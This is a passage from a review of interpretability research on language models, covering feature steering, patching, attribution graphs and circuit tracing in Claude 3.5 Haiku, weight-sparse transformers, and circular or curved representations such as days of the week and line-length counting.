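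This is good evidence for a fixed opposing effect, but it comes from one task, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more complicated results from removing ten attention heads in Pythia-410M, one at a time, that retrieve information from earlier text. Backup heads contributed more, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to these later heads still changed the suppressing heads but hardly changed the backup heads. A direct rule like B's could therefore explain the change in the suppressing heads, but the backup heads must also depend on indirect changes.

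A model may still use a feature even if removing it has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing a chosen group of components and then testing which remaining components have become more important. Removing those as well can reveal an effect that the first removal did not show.

### Activation plateaus

Small pushes can also be misleading, because they may have little effect until they pass a threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B towards various directions without changing their length. Small turns barely affected the activations near the end of the model, while larger ones had a much greater effect. The range with little effect is called an activation plateau.

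Training seems to produce these plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found similar stable regions in trained models but not in models with random weights, and the regions' boundaries sharpened during training.

Some latents have an effect only when steered strongly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured this threshold. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the selected latents in layer 20 hadn't reached it at the greatest strength tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence against a feature unless it covers a wide range of strengths.

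Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used plateaus to test a prediction from the theory of superposition. A network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress interference but preserve the features themselves. It should therefore respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push divided between two. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the parts of a push along two directions, each divided by the push that would reach the threshold along that direction alone. Their model says that the combined push reaches the threshold when

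$$r_1^{\,p}+r_2^{\,p}=1$$

If $p=2$, dividing the push between two equally sensitive directions doesn't change the total push needed. If $p$ is larger, an equal split needs a total push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a push along one direction alone.

The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions computed from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender, and 2.19 for the most active SAE latents. It was about 2 for random directions and other controls. The result for concept directions held in five other models. Rotating the concept directions towards random ones brought $p$ back down to 2.

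The effect is small, since by the formula a $p$ of 2.3 means that a mixture needs only about a 5% larger push. Imprecise directions could explain this. In an artificial network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But in preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high $p$ also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high $p$ isn't enough to identify a feature.

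### Different directions with the same effect

If a later neuron has input weights $w$, adding $s$ units of direction $u$ changes its input by $s\,(w\cdot u)$. With $w=(1,0)$, adding either 3 units of $(1,0)$ or 5 units of $(0.6,0.8)$ changes the input by 3. This is one reason latents similar to a probe direction can steer about equally well, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found. We can't tell from successful steering which of these directions the model normally uses.

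Even patching within the normal range can mislead. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The activation is $-u$ for singular subjects and $+u$ for plural ones, but no later layer reads $u$. Later layers do read $v$, but ordinary text never activates it. The direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ has strength −0.71 for singular subjects and +0.71 for plural ones, so it perfectly predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. Patching the plural value into a singular sentence adds $u+v$ to the activation, which changes $-u$ into $v$. The output may then change because the patch has activated $v$, a pathway that is dormant on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether patching in real models works through dormant pathways like this.

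### What an intervention has to show

The direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ tracks grammatical number, and changing it changes the output. On a simple reading, it meets Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature, which requires a structure to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. A stricter test must also show that later layers use the part of the direction that varies on ordinary text. Patching $u$ and $v$ separately would show that this direction fails the stricter test. Patching $u$ alone would not change the output, and neither would patching $v$ alone, because $v$ is zero on both inputs.

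The patch should come from a closely matched input so that the feature's strength stays within its normal range. Intermediate strengths should have intermediate effects unless there is a known threshold. The patch should also have a larger effect than a random change of the same size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the activation at a name with either one from a prompt containing a different name or a random vector of equal length. Comparing the two separates the effect of the new information from the effect of disrupting the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies similar controls to a vision model and finds that compensation after removing a part depends on what that part computed, not just on the size of the change.

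Before calling a direction a computational primitive, researchers must also identify the later components that read it. Holding those components at their original values should remove the patch's effect. The Kobe Bryant experiments come closer to this standard than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, because they removed latents that were active at their normal strengths and found different effects for different questions. But they don't show which components combined "Los Angeles" with "capital" to produce "Sacramento", or whether those components read the latents' directions or other directions that overlap with them.

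## Circuit tracing: how features connect into longer computations

To find out how a model gets from "Los Angeles" and "capital" to "Sacramento", researchers have to measure the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Testing every connection by intervention would take too many runs of the model, so researchers estimate the connections first, keep the strongest, and test the circuit that remains.

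### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error. This sum is exact, so they could treat the latents and the errors as parts of the model's own computation. The errors, which made up 1% to 15% of the variance, also became nodes in the circuit, although nobody can label them.

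The researchers used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much higher the model scored "are" than "is". They estimated each node's effect on this gap by multiplying the change in the node's value between the two inputs by the gap's gradient with respect to that value. Computing the effect exactly would have required patching in the node's value from the other input and running the model again. Ge and colleagues later applied the same approximation to training checkpoints.

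A single gradient can miss an effect that begins only above a threshold. Suppose the measure depends on a latent's strength $a$ through $\text{ReLU}(a-2)$, and patching raises $a$ from 0 to 4. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at $a=0$ is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 1 at five of the points and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 0.5 × 4 = 2. In their experiments, the single gradient was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

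They kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, and then selected the edges between nodes in a similar way. To check a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average preference for the right verb, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every node is set to its average. A circuit that restores the whole preference scores 1. On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Marks and colleagues scored circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier latents respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

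This comparison was unfair to neurons, because it included coordinates on which no non-linearity acts, a problem that Arora and colleagues later corrected.

For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. It has two routes. In one, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In the other, latents that detect the clause's boundaries help move this information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Much of the same circuit handles phrases such as "near the cars". The circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the model's preference for matching verbs (a faithfulness of 0.21), because the researchers set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable.

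An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, it got 62% of the professions right, while its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. Its circuit contained 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women. Removing these raised accuracy to 88.5% and reduced the match with gender to 54%, close to chance. Some retraining on the original biased data then raised accuracy to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons because they found almost none they could interpret.

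### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic for tracing how a model produces one particular token. They first replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Like the single-layer transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, it has latents that each read the stream before one layer. But each latent also has separate decoder vectors for that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

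$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the strengths of the latents that read layer $k$.

Models often keep a feature strong by adding it to the residual stream again in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produce a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaces them with latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to follow but can leave out real steps. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other in later layers. The cross-layer graph omits this process, though the original model may use it.

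Two non-linear steps remain, the attention weights and the divisor that rescales the stream. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they have in the original model on that prompt. They also add an error node for each layer and token, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

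With these steps frozen, a latent's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is its linear effect on the target. This effect adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder direction, both directly through the stream and through the frozen attention heads.

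For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a latent that promotes "Austin" might have four inputs (the numbers here are invented). A Texas latent has strength 5 and an effect of 0.5 per unit, so its edge is 2.5. A latent for naming a capital contributes 1.5, the word "Dallas" contributes 0.5 directly, and an error node contributes 0.5. The "Austin" latent's value is the sum of these, 5.

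Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into the same target. Here Texas supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 10% directly. But "Dallas" also acts through Texas. If it supplies 80% of the Texas latent's input, its total influence is 10% + 50% × 80% = 50%. For the whole graph, with the shares in a matrix $A$, the influence along paths of every length is

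$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. On one prompt that called for an acronym, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236.

The last step before testing is to group similar latents by hand. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The diagram therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgement about which differences matter.

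### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates latents for Texas, and "capital" activates latents for naming a capital. Both groups then activate latents that promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut besides this two-step route, so its preference for "Austin" need not depend entirely on the Texas latents.

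The labels simplify a lot. For example, one of the Texas latents is mainly active on text about Texas law and government. Lindsey and colleagues include it because the state is the part of its meaning that matters for this prompt.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of latents at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas latents but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the latents for naming a capital but not the Texas latents. When the researchers suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

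Some of these results were almost guaranteed. Each intervention holds the changed MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effect of one latent on another follows from the same weights that define the edge, so it has to agree with the graph. The real test is whether the effects continue through later steps, and above all whether the answer changes as predicted.

The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from swapping latents between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", although nothing in that prompt would lead to that answer. Some other swaps, all to places that aren't US states, needed a stronger intervention.

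The interventions were often larger than an ablation. In the invented example, removing Texas reduces the value of the "Austin" latent from 5 to 2.5, so it may well stay active, while reversing the sign of Texas's strength reduces it to zero. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples like this to change the output, and suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Such values are outside a latent's normal range, so the results are better evidence for which steps are connected than for how strong the connections are.

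### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Although Haiku predicts one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues found that it had candidate rhymes before it began the second line. At the line break, latents for the sound of "it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit".

The "rabbit" latents affected the last word and also helped produce "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit".

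They also added latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, one line about rain became "And all the world is wet and green." In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect at the line break but at no other token they tried. This is hard to explain if the latents only raise the probability of a word wherever they are active.

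Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may lack latents for the planned words, or the model may not choose a rhyme in advance.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into parallel routes. In one route, which estimates the size of the sum, a latent for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a latent for sums near 92. In another, which computes the last digit, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates latents for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95.

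Suppressing the latents for the final 6 left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which it would get by adding 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should give 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The "6 plus 9" latent is a necessary intermediate step, because a latent can't detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers. Suppose the numbers $x$ and $y$ contribute $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ to its value. Then

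$$[f(1)+g(4)]+[f(2)+g(3)]=[f(1)+g(3)]+[f(2)+g(4)]$$

If the latent is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left-hand side is more than twice the latent's threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above the threshold, so the latent is also active on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A set of more specific latents for particular pairs of digits avoids this problem.

The researchers derived the label "adds numbers ending in 6 and 9" from arithmetic problems, but it also fits this latent's activity in text with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the latent helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing it with the latent for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

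When asked how it got 95, Haiku described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

This account overlaps with the wave-based one in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, since a latent for numbers ending in 6 responds at intervals of 10. But waves don't describe some important latents, such as one for numbers that start with 95. Ameisen and colleagues add that their transcoder may not have divided the computation in the simplest way.

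### How closely the graphs match the model

Most of the agreement on a single prompt comes from the frozen parts and the error nodes. To test the transcoder without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues used it to replace all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model and let attention run as usual. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude very easy ones. The most likely next token stayed the same about 50% of the time. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku.

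The researchers also removed each latent in 20 graphs and measured the effect on later latents. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so they are a fairly good guide to which connections matter most. Predictions of how a change affects the inside of the model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the actual effects one layer later, but errors grew considerably over later layers. A claim about one short step therefore has better support than a claim about a long chain, unless someone has tested the whole chain, as in the Texas swap.

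Freezing attention leaves the main step of some computations unexplained, such as the search an induction head carries out. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer back to the letter of the correct option but didn't show how the model identified the correct date. Kamath and colleagues developed their analysis of attention scores to explain these missing steps.

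Error nodes can hide important steps too. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, latents for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and latents for well-known people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't normally contain the suppressed latents. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when a researcher already has some idea of what to compare.

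Each graph explains one token on one prompt, and it's hard to tell how far the explanation generalizes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore describe the same mechanism with different latents. Weights that apply to every prompt would avoid this, but they reintroduce interference. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the very largest positive weights connected latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

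Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, not a measured success rate, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They also say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples are good evidence that a model can use an intermediate step or choose a rhyme in advance, but they don't show how often it does so.

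### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections to the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over many coordinates.

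They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons, attention channels and stream coordinates that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model couldn't easily do the task without it.

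The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string. These nodes are parts of the model itself, so the circuit needs no transcoder or error nodes.

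A second circuit counts nested lists to choose between one closing bracket and two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all tokens so far, and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. After ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 distinguishes them. After twenty tokens, two open brackets give an average of only 0.1, so the circuit misclassifies the nested list as flat.

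Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the full model would close long nested lists wrongly, and then confirmed that it did. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score on the original task, because the researchers hadn't used this behaviour to find it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the two kinds of model may solve this task in a similar way.

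These circuits aren't fully separate from the rest of the model. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to other parts, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. In more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

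Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and the models were much smaller than Haiku.

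### From complete explanation to practical use

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let other researchers build attribution graphs for models with public weights. Each model still needs its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

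The connections in a graph may also help in choosing latents for steering. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Arad and colleagues had selected latents by the words they promote, a method that misses latents that act mainly through other latents.

Researchers now disagree more about how to use these tools than about whether they find anything real. An article on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring latents and circuits, argues that current methods are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions, and that the field should put more effort into using them. Barez and colleagues list six research orientations in their 2026 survey, including the "ambitious" aim of complete mechanistic understanding and the "pragmatic" orientation that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had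 adopted.

Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone and think it quite likely that significantly different methods will follow. They hope such tools will help audit models for deception or hidden goals, but warn of a very significant chance that the current method would miss the computation that matters. If it found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

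## Evidence for units other than single directions

Each latent in an attribution graph has one direction, but the values of some properties lie on a circle or a longer curve that takes several directions to describe. The days of the week are the best-studied example.

### A test for features that don't split

A feature doesn't count as two-dimensional just because it spans a plane. Latitude and longitude span one too, but they are separate features, since we can describe either without the other. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They define a feature as a function that gives each input on which it is active a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift this space so that its coordinates divide into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways:

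- $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- $a$ and $b$ are never active together, as with dog breeds if each breed has its own axis.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information is how much you can learn about one from the other. If seven equally common days are evenly spaced on a circle, with no noise, identifying a day takes 2.81 bits. The two coordinates have at least 1.95 bits of mutual information at every rotation, so they are far from independent. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit into a narrow band along a straight line. A line passes through at most two of the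 seven days (29%). If seven dog breeds each had their own axis, six of them (86%) would be at zero on any one axis.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions. They expected an SAE to represent a circle with such a group rather than with two latents, because the two would both be active almost all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They then reconstructed GPT-2's activations from one group at a time and scored the results. Days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, and their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They found few other groups they could interpret, and don't know whether their method missed some or such features are rare.

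### What the calendar circles do

A circle in the activations might be a by-product of which words appear together, as Prieto and colleagues showed with their word-count networks. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems despite having both circles, so a model can have the circle and still not be able to calculate with it.

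They found a plane in the activations at the starting day's token in which the seven days form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle. They concluded that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

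In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) instead found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. They could change the month or the number of months separately just before this MLP, but could reliably change only the result just after it.

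They tested this by swapping activations between tasks. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model often produced the sum before it wrapped around at 12, giving different numbers for 9 and 21 although both correspond to September. When the model got a month question wrong, this method still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases, so in those cases the error came from converting the sum to a month.

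Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each corresponding to waves with a period tied to base 10, such as 2, 5 or 10, rather than to the 12 months or 7 days of the week. A circle representing the answer doesn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

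The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible. Moving a day around its circle changes which day enters the calculation, and so the answer, whether or not the model calculates by rotating along that circle. The intervention by Engels and colleagues therefore shows that the model reads the circle, but not that it computes with it. The addition step doesn't support single directions as the unit either, because each of its waves needs a sine and a cosine. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers with these waves, but they had to make them ten times their usual size, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

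### A continuous ring or seven separate states

If days form a continuous circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. They then steered the model's activations from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

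Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer through the days in order. On the straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the model sometimes favoured unrelated words near the midpoint. For weekdays, the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without steering by a total of 0.34 over the whole curve and 0.93 over the whole straight line. The curve also did better for months, letters and people's ages. A search for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs gave a path that followed the curve more closely than a straight line does.

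However, they steered at layer 28 of 32, where few layers remain to process the change. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2, and its output changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly in between. Small pushes had the least effect at seven places, one for each day, as if each day had its own activation plateau.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation towards Monday, and "very late" moves it towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's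 departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When the text was uncertain between two days, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed close to one day's angle but moved towards the centre of the circle, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. On web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

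This evidence fits seven discrete states arranged in a circle better than a continuous ring. Part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, but a weaker pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded them. The days of the week are also discrete, so the finding may not apply to quantities that vary smoothly.

### Counting the characters in a line

The number of characters in a line comes closer to such a quantity. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts their text has to compute whether the next word will fit. In the main example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

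**Counting.** The model has to work out the character count because its tokens vary in length. Several attention heads in its first layer attend to the last line break for a few tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Different heads switch at different distances from the line break. Together they roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens and an average length of about four characters, adjusting for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve. Heads in the second layer then refine the estimate.

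**Storing the count.** The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Although a linear readout predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, the model does not store it as a strength along a single direction. Distinguishing 150 counts that way would require some very long vectors, and the rescaling before each layer would remove much of the difference in length. Giving each count its own direction would avoid this problem but take 150 dimensions. The curve needs far fewer dimensions, keeps the vectors similar in length, and bends enough to keep neighbouring counts apart.

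**Comparing the count with the line width.** The tokens for line breaks store the length of the line they end, on a similar curve. A "boundary head" compares the two curves. Suppose, to simplify, that both are circles on which each character adds an angle $\omega$. If the head's query matrix rotates the current count $i$ forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, its match with line width $k$ is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon)\big)\cos(\omega k)+\sin\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon)\big)\sin(\omega k)=\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

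The match is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored $i$ and $k$ each as a strength along a single direction, the match would be proportional to $i\times k$, which grows as the line gets longer and has no peak near its end.

One boundary head produces about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Together they distinguish all the values that matter.

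Whether the next word fits on a line depends on whether it is longer than the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the model, these two quantities lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary in the combined space can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the average activations correctly ranked a pair of places, one with a line break and one without, 91% of the time.

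Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Doing this in only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

The researchers also used their account of the counting mechanism to find an input that disrupts the model's line-break predictions. In records of code changes, the symbols "@@" mark a place from which to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to them. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary text about aluminum, these heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly related to code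 or separators. This is good evidence for the counting mechanism, because the researchers hadn't used such inputs to find it.

### Covering a curve with latents

None of this proves that a dictionary of single directions is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten latents that together cover the counting curve. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ten latents reconstruct the averages for all 150 counts quite accurately.

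The sparsity penalty encourages a sparse autoencoder to cover a curve like this with many latents. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius one. Strengths can't be negative, but four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct any point exactly, with at most two active at once. A point at 45 degrees needs two latents with a strength of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. With twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, the two nearest any point can reconstruct it, and their strengths never add up to more than about 1.04. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with twelve latents than with four, and lower still with more. Each latent could have a sensible label, such as "around March", without showing that the feature's values lie on a circle.

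In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish "capture", where one small group of latents describes a whole curve, from "tiling", where different latents cover different parts. They trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found a wasteful mixture of the two. Reconstructions of a curve kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

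Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several problems with SAEs. If many tilings describe a curve equally well, two random seeds can produce different latents without either set being wrong. This fits the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents occupy much the same subspace in every run. Steering with one latent may also work badly because it pushes the activation off the curve.

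The tiling isn't always arbitrary, though. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes covered the counting curve with latents that had very similar ranges, apart from some extra latents for particular line widths. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, which has no equivalent on a circle, anchors the pattern.

Latents also help researchers find curves. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Latents led them to the separate counts for the current line and the line width. But what these latents did became clear only when the researchers measured the latents' activity at every position in artificially wrapped text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found that automatic labels often miss what such latents do in counting.

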